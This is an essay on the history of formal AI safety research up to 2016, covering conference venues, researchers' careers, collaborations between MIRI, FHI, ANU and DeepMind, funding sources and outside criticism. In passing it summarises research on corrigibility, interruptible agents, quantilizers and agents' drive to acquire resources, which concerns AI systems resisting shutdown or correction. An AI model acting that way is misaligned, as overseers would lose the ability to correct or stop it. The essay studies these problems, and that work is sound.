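The AAAI conference holds small workshops on particular subjects alongside its main programme. In 2014, a workshop on agents that must cooperate without prior coordination included a paper by several of the researchers who had used Löb's theorem to make programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper suited the workshop because researchers who studied multi-agent systems were already interested in the subject.

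The next two workshops were about ethics. The first was held in Austin on 25 January 2015, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, edited its papers. The workshop published Armstrong's paper on agents that change their goals, the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues, and Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* lists them with papers on teaching ethics through science fiction and on whether a system may lie to persuade someone. MIRI had posted the corrigibility paper three months earlier, with a note that the workshop had accepted it.

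The second ethics workshop took place in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. Its organisers included Walsh, Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, according to dblp's *AAAI Workshop*. The workshop listed AI as a threat to or saviour of humanity among its topics, so authors could address that subject openly.

Jessica Taylor of MIRI spoke in the first session, according to the schedule published by the Future of Life Institute. She discussed quantilizers, a proposed alternative to agents that maximise. A machine that always takes the action with the highest score may choose something extreme that its designers never considered. A quantilizer starts from the actions a person might plausibly take, keeps the best-scoring tenth, for example, and picks one of those at random. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it would be for the person, so the quantilizer causes at most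 ten times as much harm on average as the person would. This guarantee is useful only if ordinary behaviour is very safe, and a quantilizer also gives up some of the benefit of the best action.

Two other safety papers were posters. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares presented a mathematical model of Omohundro's claim that agents with many different goals will try to acquire resources, and Kaj Sotala presented a paper on how to define human values for machines that learn them. The poster session and coffee break shared a slot of about an hour, so authors could talk to interested people individually but could not present a full derivation to an audience.

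### UAI 2016

The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) was a more demanding venue than the AGI series and better known to machine learning researchers. Its 2016 meeting, held in Jersey City from 25 to 29 June, accepted Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents. The paper's announcement called UAI "one of the most prestigious" conferences in machine learning, though authors have reasons to praise a venue that has accepted their work.

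UAI 2016's *Call for Papers* set a deadline of 1 March and a limit of nine pages, plus one for references. Review was double-blind, and authors could respond to the first reviews from 14 to 18 April, before the organisers announced their decisions on 6 May. Papers that had already appeared in a refereed venue were not eligible, so researchers could not resubmit one from an AGI conference.

Even this process did not guarantee that anyone checked every proof. Authors could attach supplementary material, but reviewers did not have to read it, so a theorem whose proof didn't fit into nine pages might appear with only the main steps reviewed.

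The proceedings of the 32nd Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (2016) contain 85 papers, three of them from the groups in Canberra, Oxford, California and London. The three are *Safely Interruptible Agents*; the prize-winning paper on Thompson sampling by Leike and colleagues; and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. The last is about agents that must learn to predict one another, which is difficult because each must consider that its opponent may be as sophisticated as itself.

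Only the paper on interruptible agents dealt directly with human control. Its abstract, in UAI 2016's *Accepted Papers*, describes results for Q-learning and Sarsa, two algorithms that the conference's readers already knew. The other two papers present theorems about learning and decision-making, which a reader could judge without any interest in AI safety.

In 2016, UAI and AGI-16 both took place close to larger conferences. UAI directly followed ICML, the big machine learning conference in New York. AGI-16 directly followed IJCAI, also in New York, and took place alongside three smaller meetings on related subjects at The New School. People who had travelled to one of the large conferences could stay a few days longer and hear a paper on safety.

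### What authors gained from each outlet

The outlets differed in how much checking they gave a paper, how quickly they published it and who was likely to read it:

| Outlet | Who checked the paper | Time from submission to publication | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-11 | Anonymous reviewers | 5 months | People who wanted to build general AI |
| AGI Impacts and its journal issue | Double-blind reviewers for the abstract, the editor for the article | At least 16 months | Philosophers and the AGI community |
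| AAAI ethics workshops | Workshop organisers or reviewers | Several months | AI researchers interested in ethics |
| UAI 2016 | Double-blind reviewers, with a reply from the authors | Under 4 months | Researchers in machine learning and probability |
| Technical reports and forum posts | Colleagues beforehand, any reader afterwards | Hours to weeks | People who already followed the subject |

UAI offered the best combination of scrutiny, speed and academic credit. In computer science, a full paper at a selective conference can count as much as a journal article in university hiring, while a workshop paper usually counts for much less. Papers at the AGI conferences fell between the two. They went through review and appeared with a major publisher, but a machine learning hiring committee might not have known the conferences.

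One advantage AGI conferences still had over UAI was that their audience already took the idea of a superhuman machine seriously, so authors did not have to spend several pages of a ten-page paper defending it. Orseau and Ring could immediately ask what happens when the environment can read an agent's code. At UAI, authors did better with a problem that applied to existing algorithms.

Workshops offered less credit than conferences but more freedom to present unfinished work. The corrigibility paper ends without a solution, which would have been a serious handicap at a conference that selects for strong results. It suited a workshop, where the aim was to persuade others to work on the problem.

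Technical reports and forum posts let researchers publish an idea immediately and at any length. Armstrong proposed utility indifference in an FHI technical report in 2010, five years before his workshop paper on the subject. The full paper on logical induction runs to more than 100 pages, too long for any conference described here to publish whole. Earlier work by Garrabrant and colleagues, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, fitted into ten pages at AGI-16.

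MIRI did not sharply separate papers from forum posts. Its June 2016 newsletter, reposted by the Future of Life Institute, lists the papers for UAI and AGI-16 under "Research updates", together with two new posts on its own research forum. One post describes two problems with a version of utility indifference. Newsletter readers would have learned of these problems straight away, but someone who knew only Armstrong's workshop paper would have had no reason to look for them on a forum.

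## How researchers moved and wrote papers together

Several people who later connected the four groups were on the programme or prize list of AGI-11 in August 2011. Yudkowsky and Dewey each had a paper there, Orseau and Ring won the theory prize, and AGI-11 paid the travel costs of Everitt, then a student in Stockholm. None of the five worked at ANU, FHI or DeepMind at the time. Five years later, Everitt was at ANU, Orseau was at DeepMind, and Dewey had joined a grant-maker after working at FHI.

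### Seven careers

Jan Leike worked at three of the four groups and wrote a paper with researchers from the fourth. According to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*, he came to ANU from Freiburg in Germany, took his doctorate under Hutter, and spent six months at FHI before joining DeepMind. He was already at FHI when it announced his 2016 student prize, so he probably joined DeepMind around the end of that year. At ANU he proved theorems about AIXI. *Jan Leike*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, lists early work at DeepMind on learning from human feedback and later work at OpenAI on the alignment of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

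Everitt changed subject earlier, from search and optimisation to AI safety. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc* lists his papers in both areas, including the three safety papers he co-wrote for AGI-16.

Dewey moved from research to grant-making. SIAI counted him as an associate in 2012, the year FHI hired him. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which he wrote with Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, still lists FHI as his affiliation. By the time that paper appeared online, he was moving or had moved to Open Philanthropy, where he described himself as the officer in charge of risks from advanced AI (Dewey, 2017). After leaving, he worked independently. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI alignment projects 2022* (2022) describes a $175,000 grant for a website about AI risk and proposals for safety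 experiments.

Armstrong stayed at FHI for most of the period and later co-founded the company Aligned AI. MIRI's *Our Team* page still listed him as a research associate in December 2024. The page may have been out of date, since it also listed Demski, who had left that August.

| Researcher | Posts up to 2016 | Moves after 2016 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Everitt | Student in Stockholm (2011), then doctoral student at ANU | DeepMind, where he co-wrote its 2025 paper on AGI safety | AGI-11; Lifeboat Foundation |
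| Jan Leike | ANU; FHI (2016) | DeepMind (about the start of 2017); OpenAI (2021); Anthropic (May 2024), where he co-leads alignment science | Wikipedia; MATS |
| Laurent Orseau | AgroParisTech (2011); DeepMind (by June 2016) | At DeepMind in 2017; co-wrote a paper with Hutter and Legg in 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Daniel Dewey | SIAI associate; FHI (from 2012); Open Philanthropy (by 2016) | Independent work on grants | Russell and colleagues; Open Philanthropy |
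| Paul Christiano | MIRI collaborator (from 2012); FHI associate; adviser to Open Philanthropy and intern at OpenAI (2016) | Left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center | Future of Life Institute; Open Philanthropy |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI (from 2011); also a MIRI associate | Co-founded Aligned AI | MIRI |
| Marcus Hutter | IDSIA (from 2000); ANU (from 2006) | DeepMind (2019), with an honorary chair at ANU | Hutter |

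After 2016 most of the moves were to AI companies, and people in Hutter's circle went to DeepMind in particular. Legg had co-founded it, and Orseau, Leike, Everitt and finally Hutter joined. John Aslanides, whose master's thesis Leike and Hutter supervised, has worked there since 2017, as Aslanides notes in *About*. Old contacts also wrote papers together later. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* lists a paper Hutter wrote with Joel Veness, who had built the AIXI approximation that played Pac-Man, and Eren Sezener, who wrote one of the two safety papers at AGI-15.

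None of the seven took a salaried research post at MIRI. MIRI mostly hired people it had met at its own events, and it connected with everyone else in ways that cost less than a salary.

### Associates, workshops and a colloquium

SIAI couldn't afford to employ everyone whose research it wanted, so it made some of them research associates. They received no salary, but the institute might pay for their travel to a conference where they presented relevant work. In the LessWrong discussion *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, someone asked whether associates could do research full time. The answer was no, because that would require more money, whereas the associate programme supported some extra research at almost no cost.

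Associates added usefully to SIAI's output, publishing four peer-reviewed papers in 2012 by its own count. Hibbard wrote two of them and Dewey one, all for AGI-12. Counting these papers as SIAI's makes it look larger than it was, because Hibbard had a post at the University of Wisconsin.

Associateships also suited people with jobs outside research. MIRI's team page describes Vanessa Kosoy, another associate, as an algorithm engineer at a technology company. Kosoy wrote "Optimal Predictors", one of the five results MIRI later chose to show Open Philanthropy.

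In May 2014 MIRI started MIRIx, a programme that paid for workshops organised by other people. MIRI (2014) invited applications from mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers. A workshop could be as simple as a few friends reading MIRI's papers together over snacks and then going out to dinner, or it could be several days of work on one problem. In some cases MIRI offered to have a researcher give tutorials at the first meeting, in person or by Skype.

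The self-modification paper by Everitt and colleagues grew out of one of these workshops. All four authors were at ANU, and they thanked two other participants, David Johnston and Samuel Rathmanner. Aslanides, Leike and Orseau read drafts. The paper therefore had help from MIRI and comments from a researcher at DeepMind, but neither organisation is listed as an affiliation, so a count of joint papers would miss such links.

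MIRI's workshops also served as job trials. When MIRI introduced Fallenstein and Soares as new staff, it said that Fallenstein had attended four workshops and that Soares, a former Google engineer, had worked through much of MIRI's reading list in time for the one in December 2013. A summer programme for new researchers in 2015 led to several more hires. MIRI treated this outreach as part of its work, and its measures of success included the numbers of associates, joint papers and outsiders who had produced a technical result.

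MIRI and FHI ran a colloquium series from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) set out three weeks of talks, weekend workshops and open discussion days at its Berkeley offices, on subjects such as transparency and how to specify preferences. The speakers included Stuart Russell, Bart Selman of Cornell and Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI. These speakers had established careers in AI, whereas the associateships and MIRIx had mostly attracted people who already cared about MIRI's problems.

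### Agents that predict each other

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) relied on both ANU's theory of learning and MIRI's work on self-reference. The paper is about how an agent can learn to predict other agents that are trying to predict it. Leike was at ANU, and Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein were at MIRI.

An agent like AIXI learns by ruling out hypotheses, so it needs at least one hypothesis that describes the other agents correctly. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they all start with a grain of truth about each other and always choose the best action given their beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

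It is hard to find a large set of strategies for the players to consider, because the set must include the best strategy for a player who is considering that same set. Otherwise, the other players will have no correct hypothesis about that player. Leike and colleagues gave a small example that works, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player following any strategy in their set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player betrays, and betrays from then on. The best plan against such an opponent is to cooperate until betrayal seems close and then betray first, which is also a strategy in the set.

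The example fails if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A player might want to betray once to see how the opponent reacts and then go back to cooperating, which no strategy in the set does. AIXI has a similar problem because it considers only computable environments. No computer can run AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

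Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had already devised a tool for this kind of circularity in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when that program consults the same oracle. Let T be a program that can flip coins and consult the oracle O, let x be its input, and let p be a probability. The oracle must obey two rules:

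$$
\begin{aligned}
\Pr(T\text{ outputs }1\text{ on }x)>p\;&\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1\\
\Pr(T\text{ outputs }0\text{ on }x)>1-p\;&\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0
\end{aligned}
$$

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5. Between those values, it can treat the missing 20% as part of either output's probability. Hutter's group had interpreted the same kind of missing probability as an agent's chance of dying.

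Letting the oracle answer at random also prevents paradoxes. A program could ask the oracle which output the program is more likely to produce, and then produce the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs each half the time, so neither output is more likely and the oracle has broken no rule.

Leike and colleagues built an AIXI-style agent that considers every environment a program can compute with the oracle's help. To choose between two actions, it uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

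$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})+1\big),$$

where V is the value of each action on a scale from 0 to 1. If left is worth 0.7 and right 0.4, this probability is 0.65. The agent asks whether it is above one half, gets the answer 1 and goes left. If the two actions are worth the same, the oracle may pick at random, which does no harm. The agent never has to establish that there is a tie, one of the difficulties that Leike and Hutter had found with AIXI.

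Leike and colleagues proved that the best strategy for such an agent is computable with the oracle's help. The set of environments therefore includes worlds containing other agents of the same kind, so each agent can consider that its opponent may be as capable as it is. The set also includes every computable strategy, which makes it far larger than the sets for which game theorists had previously solved the problem.

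No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, and the 2015 proof that one exists did not show how to find it. Leike and colleagues supplied a method. At stage k, a computer assigns provisional answers to the first k questions, runs the relevant programs for k steps, and checks that the answers satisfy the rules so far. It then adds one more question and uses a finer scale of probabilities, returning to an earlier stage whenever it cannot continue. It can return to each stage only a limited number of times, so the answers eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have.

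A grain of truth is not enough if the agents do not know what game they are in. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match. Suppose player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always showing heads, and player 2 could win every round by showing the opposite of player 1's pattern. But both may keep playing this way if their initial weights make them nearly certain that any change would end all reward.

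Leike's work at ANU on Thompson sampling provided a remedy, because an agent that uses this method explores enough to correct bad initial weights. If every agent in a computable multi-agent environment uses it, the probability that each is playing within a small margin of its best reply tends to 1. This result applies only to situations the agents reach. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone, as when both players in the prisoner's dilemma betray each other forever.

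The proofs of these results about several agents are in Leike's ANU thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), not in the conference paper. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues wrote that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. The 2016 paper had concentrated on unknown games, which require a different kind of agent. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing solution and more complete proofs of many of the other results.

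That correction came nine years later and had four authors. Leike and Taylor had written the original 2016 paper, and Hutter had commented on it. The fourth, Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo, had not been involved. By then Leike worked at Anthropic, Taylor at a small organisation called Median Group, and Hutter at DeepMind and ANU.

### One community or several?

By the end of 2016, joint papers connected all four groups. Hutter had written with Leike, Leike with Fallenstein, Fallenstein with Armstrong, Armstrong with Orseau, and Orseau with Hutter. The earliest of these papers, Orseau and Hutter's on knowledge-seeking agents, dates from 2013. People at FHI and SIAI had written together before then, but their joint papers were mostly in prose.

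The groups were only loosely connected. FHI's connection to the others depended on Armstrong, and only one paper directly linked ANU and MIRI. Most papers still came from within a single group, and each group had its own methods. ANU proved theorems about learning agents, MIRI worked on logic and self-reference, and Armstrong adjusted utility functions. The researchers formed one community in that they read each other's work, met and hired each other, but they were pursuing several research programmes.

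These researchers worked closely together but still found mistakes in each other's work. Armstrong co-wrote the corrigibility paper that exposed the loophole in the kind of method he had developed, and Everitt and colleagues showed that Hibbard had proved less than a designer would want. Such criticism worked best on technical errors and rarely addressed the assumption that an advanced AI would behave like an ideal agent maximising a utility function. People who rejected that assumption had little reason to study the proofs. Drexler challenged the assumption in 2019 while working at FHI.

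The shortage of independent critics complicated Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI's research. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Both had worked at FHI, and Dewey had been a MIRI associate. Christiano, one of four technical advisers, had collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for work that favoured newer staff, partly because Christiano might have contributed to older papers.

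It also hired eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, but had trouble finding anyone with the right background for the paper on computer-assisted proof. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work but wanted it kept confidential, so none of the eight saw it and only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

The assessment was largely critical of MIRI's research despite these connections, but they make one part of it hard to interpret. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply because he had thought about it longest. His past work with MIRI could also explain his optimism, and the published account gives no way to tell these explanations apart.

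The same few people went on assessing each other. Open Philanthropy gave Dewey two grants of $175,000. He received the earlier one when he left the organisation, to summarise alignment research and look for promising projects. Beckstead was the grant investigator.

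## Who paid for the research

Open Philanthropy became the main funder of MIRI and FHI only after 2016. Before that, the two groups relied on a few rich individuals, an Oxford research school and an insurance company. Australian public money funded Hutter's group in Canberra. Only DeepMind had large sums to spend. The rows in the table don't add up to a meaningful total, because some amounts are yearly budgets, others are grants for several years, and the 2015 programme includes FHI's $1.8 million.

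| Group | Years | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIAI | Year to February 2011 | Raised $500,000–700,000, spent about $500,000 | Private donors, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel |
| MIRI | 2015 | Raised $1.6 million, spent $1.65 million | Mainly donors |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| MIRI | Three years from 2017 | $3.75 million | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million | Oxford Martin School |
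| FHI | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Amlin, a reinsurance company |
| FHI | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | Private donors |
| FHI | Awarded 2015 | $1.8 million | Future of Life Institute |
| FHI | 2017 and 2018 | £1.6 million and £13.3 million | Open Philanthropy |
| ANU | 2009–2017 | No published sum for Hutter's projects | Australian Research Council and others |
| DeepMind | January 2014 | $400 million to £400 million, according to press reports | Google, for the whole company |
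| 37 teams, including MIRI and FHI | Awarded 2015 | About $7.1 million | Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy |

### A few private donors in California

SIAI's staff gave GiveWell rough figures in conversation, and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, later added that gross receipts were $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher in 2010. If so, Thiel provided somewhat less than 40% of the past year's income.

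Most of the money went on people. The four full-time employees earned about $226,000 between them, with Yudkowsky earning the most at $80,000. The visitor programme cost about $15,000 a month. Peter de Blanc, who posted his paper on ontological crises that May, received room and board and $1,500 a month. The staff had no immediate plans for more money. They thought a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they had to lay the groundwork first.

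With this kind of funding, nobody outside SIAI had to approve a research topic. De Blanc didn't have to convince a grant panel that his question, what happens to a goal when physics changes, belonged to some discipline. SIAI did have to convince its donors, and it did so by argument. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a donor, met Yudkowsky for four hours in a roadside café in California in March 2009. In a talk published by the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn recalled leaving persuaded that the main argument deserved to be taken seriously, even though SIAI belonged to neither industry nor academia.

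In the same talk, Tallinn urged the groups to "write code and design formal models" so that people would stop mistaking their ideas for babble, and he was glad that MIRI was doing this in earnest. MIRI had already turned to mathematics by then, so his praise shows that at least one important donor wanted the change, but not that donors caused it.

By 2015 MIRI was spending more than three times as much as SIAI had in early 2011. It ran a summer and a winter fundraiser that year. Its director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy that he would spend no additional time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. With more money than that, MIRI wanted to put $5 million into prizes for solving open technical problems. It had $2.4–2.6 million in reserve at the time, enough for a little over a year.

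### How FHI's money pulled it towards other subjects

According to Sandberg, FHI got 60% of its funding from 2005 to 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The Martin School, which the computing writer James Martin had endowed, gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Amlin gave £0.9 million and private donors gave £0.76 million. These amounts, which Sandberg also lists, total £4.16 million and roughly match his percentages.

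Sandberg also mentions £225,000 from a private donor that supplemented the second Martin School grant, but it is unclear whether the £0.76 million includes it. If it doesn't, the shares become 57%, 21% and 22%, which still round to the same split. More importantly, the split appears to leave out the European Union's funding for the project on human enhancement and the $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute.

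Each of these figures covers more than AI safety. The money also paid for work on human extinction, copying brains into computers, ethics and insurance, and Sandberg doesn't say how much went to each.

Amlin's money had the clearest effect on what people worked on. Insurers relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether a shared error could bring down many of them at once, as had happened to banks in 2008. FHI studied biases and systemic risks in insurance and in 2015 produced a scoring system for systemic risk. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute.

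The second Martin School grant was for studying long-range technological change, a description broad enough to include AI. The programme it supported brought in Vincent Müller, who organised the AGI Impacts conference. It also produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which was unrelated to controlling an agent. The school expected its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, and it paid for policy outreach by those that could.

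In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes, someone at FHI wrote that without enough unrestricted money, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing some less relevant work. The writer worried that private donors would see this work and decide not to give, leaving FHI even more dependent on academic funders.

### Public money in Canberra

The Australian Research Council (ARC), a government body that funds university research, supported much of Hutter's work. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), on a version of AIXI that a computer could run, acknowledges ARC grant DP0988049. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) acknowledges the same grant and also thanks NICTA, the national computing centre where Hutter had worked. The Australian government also funded NICTA, partly through the ARC.

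DP0988049 was probably the grant for Australian National University's *From Universal Induction to Intelligent Systems*, which ran from January 2009 to December 2012, since the first two digits of an ARC grant number usually give the year in which the funding starts. Hutter promised a universal theory of intelligent learning systems that would serve as a "gold standard" for people writing smart software. A second project, Australian National University's *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, ran from July 2012 to June 2017. Ordinary reinforcement learning works well when the world has few states, but designers had to find those states by hand in a stream of raw observations, and Hutter wanted to automate this step.

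Neither project description mentions safety or gives a sum. Hutter had a grant, DP150104590, whose number places it in the ARC scheme's 2015 round. The Australian Government's *Great discoveries* (2014) announced A$250 million for 665 projects in that round, an average of about A$376,000 each. Hutter's publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, credits the grant with supporting a textbook.

The doctoral students drew on several sources of funding. Hutter, in *Available Jobs and Student Projects*, values an ANU scholarship at around $30,000 a year plus a fee waiver, for three to four years, and warns that people from outside Australia find one hard to get. That figure is recent, and scholarships between 2010 and 2016 may have been smaller. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a later thesis under Hutter, thanks the Islamic Development Bank and the ARC for paying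 for the degree. Leike, in his 2016 ANU thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, thanks the ARC and all three of the other groups (DeepMind, MIRI and FHI), among others, for supporting his travel.

Public funding had a different effect here than at FHI. Hutter's public grants supported theory he already wanted to develop, and a safety paper could use the same agent model with little extra work. But these projects did not require anyone to write one, which may partly explain why the group's explicit safety work came so late. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge no grant in their paper on self-modification. Hutter did receive private money specifically for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* lists a recommended grant of $276,000 to him for a formal investigation of the subject.

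### Investors who wanted DeepMind to listen

DeepMind was a company, so its early money came from investors. Thiel was among the first, and Luke Nosek represented Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. Tallinn invested later. He approached Hassabis in early 2011 after hearing him speak at a conference, probably FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference that January. By Tallinn's own account, his investment fund joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

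Google did not announce what it paid for DeepMind in January 2014. Press reports ranged from about $400 million to about £400 million (roughly $660 million at the time). At those prices, a 1% stake would have been worth between $4 million and $7 million. Even the lowest figure was several hundred times MIRI's annual spending, but Google was buying a whole company, and safety research was only a small part of that company's work.

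Tallinn wanted his investment in DeepMind to give him influence. He called his method "invest-to-be-heard" and described it as a way to hang around in a start-up's kitchen and talk about AI safety to anyone who would listen. He also joined DeepMind's board. Over lunch, Hassabis showed him a video of the Atari program sending the ball behind the wall in Breakout. Tallinn admired the achievement, but he also thought it was a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with a machine suddenly showing an ability nobody expected.

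Tallinn believed that he and Nosek had persuaded DeepMind to take the risks of AI seriously. He cited the company's help in organising the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and its signing of an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. But he was judging his own strategy, and DeepMind seems to have published no formal safety work until 2016. The investors probably did more to make its leaders willing to discuss the risks than to direct its research.

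### The 2015 grant programme

Soon after the Puerto Rico conference, Musk gave $10 million to its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute set aside $6 million for a first round of grants and received proposals from nearly 300 applicants.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the grant-maker added $1,186,000 because its staff, who had followed the applications, concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. The total of just under $7.2 million is close to the $7.1 million for 37 teams reported in the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report*. The average award was about $190,000.

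Under the terms of Musk's donation, the institute also had to pay out $2 million a year for three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding. If the institute had spent half of the first year's $2 million on one-year projects and half on three-year projects, it would have had only $1 million of commitments in each of the next two years, leaving $2 million of the $6 million unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant could pay for the shorter projects, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

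Other rules affected who applied. Universities could take no more than 15% of a grant for overheads such as buildings and administration, and some applicants did not know whether they had to negotiate this with their institution. The institute told finalists that it was more likely to fund proposals under $100,000, which was little money for a well-funded laboratory given the long application. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought the low budgets might partly explain why the chosen projects included relatively little deep learning.

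The programme funded much more than formal AI safety, including projects on explaining an AI's decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons. It also helped pay for two of the formal results from 2016. The annual report lists *Logical Induction* under Fallenstein's grant at MIRI and *Safely Interruptible Agents*, DeepMind's first formal safety paper, under Bostrom's at FHI. Musk's money therefore supported the Oxford half of the DeepMind paper.

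The same list of "AI Safety Publications" includes an article on legal liability for autonomous machines and one on using hash functions for statistical inference. Many winners seem to have continued research close to their earlier work, so the $7.1 million overstates how much the programme added to the kind of work MIRI and FHI were doing. The money also arrived after most of the period's formal papers were written. The institute spent $2.6 million in 2016, 84% of it on research, and most of the payments to teams were first instalments.

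FHI's researchers won $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total, in a competition whose applicants, organisers and funders had close ties. Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, helped to run the competition and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts for its grant. He was also a friend of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to add money. Five applicants were or had been FHI employees or associates. MIRI submitted two proposals, and Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and was satisfied that the review panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either universities or the existing safety groups. However, its assessment was not independent, because it had paid for part of the programme.

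### Open Philanthropy takes over

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to fund four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of strong reservations about the research. MIRI (2016) described the $500,000 as its largest grant to date and its second-largest contribution overall. Together with $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, a private donor, the grant was meant to help MIRI double its research team if its other donors kept giving.

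A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. MIRI therefore depended on one funder at least as heavily as SIAI had depended on Thiel in 2011. Open Philanthropy, however, had asked academics to review MIRI's papers and had published its doubts. In 2016 it had warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. MIRI still did not need a journal's approval, but it now had to answer to technical reviewers its main donor had chosen.

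Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million in 2018, more than three times the £4.16 million that FHI had raised from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors up to 2016. The grant was unrestricted, so researchers no longer had to take on subjects such as insurance to get funding. But the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity to hire people even before it froze hiring, and FHI never spent a large part of the grant.

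## What outside experts made of the work

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky advised donors not to give to MIRI. He later ran Open Philanthropy, which first gave MIRI money in 2016. Karnofsky was a charity evaluator, not a computer scientist, but his criticism was public and detailed, and specialists took up several of the same questions in 2016.

### Karnofsky's case against SIAI

Karnofsky (2012) posted his assessment of SIAI on LessWrong that May. It became the site's most upvoted article, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on him. The first of his three objections to the institute's argument bears directly on formal AI safety. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody switched on an AI whose goals SIAI had formally argued were safe, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. The proof might contain an error, or its definition of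 safety might be wrong, as has often happened with security proofs in cryptography. He also thought complex plans usually failed without feedback, and nobody could test this one first.

Karnofsky's second objection was that SIAI ignored the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool, like other software, and thought such a tool could help people design a safe agent, which would make earlier theory unnecessary. He complained that SIAI assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. Omohundro's paper on AI drives built that assumption into its definition of AI.

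He also thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant by the time powerful AI arrived.

Karnofsky also doubted the organisation. It published little for its size, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Few people with relevant expertise had endorsed its arguments. Moshe Looks, the lead AGI developer at Google, was an exception. In a 2011 discussion with Karnofsky, Tallinn quoted Looks as having told AI developers at an Oxford conference that they should listen to Yudkowsky.

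Luke Muehlhauser, who ran SIAI, read a draft and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one that SIAI had not answered clearly in writing. In his full reply, he accepted that theory could at best reduce the risk. He said SIAI had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and had focused first on building a community because it lacked the money and mathematicians for a research team.

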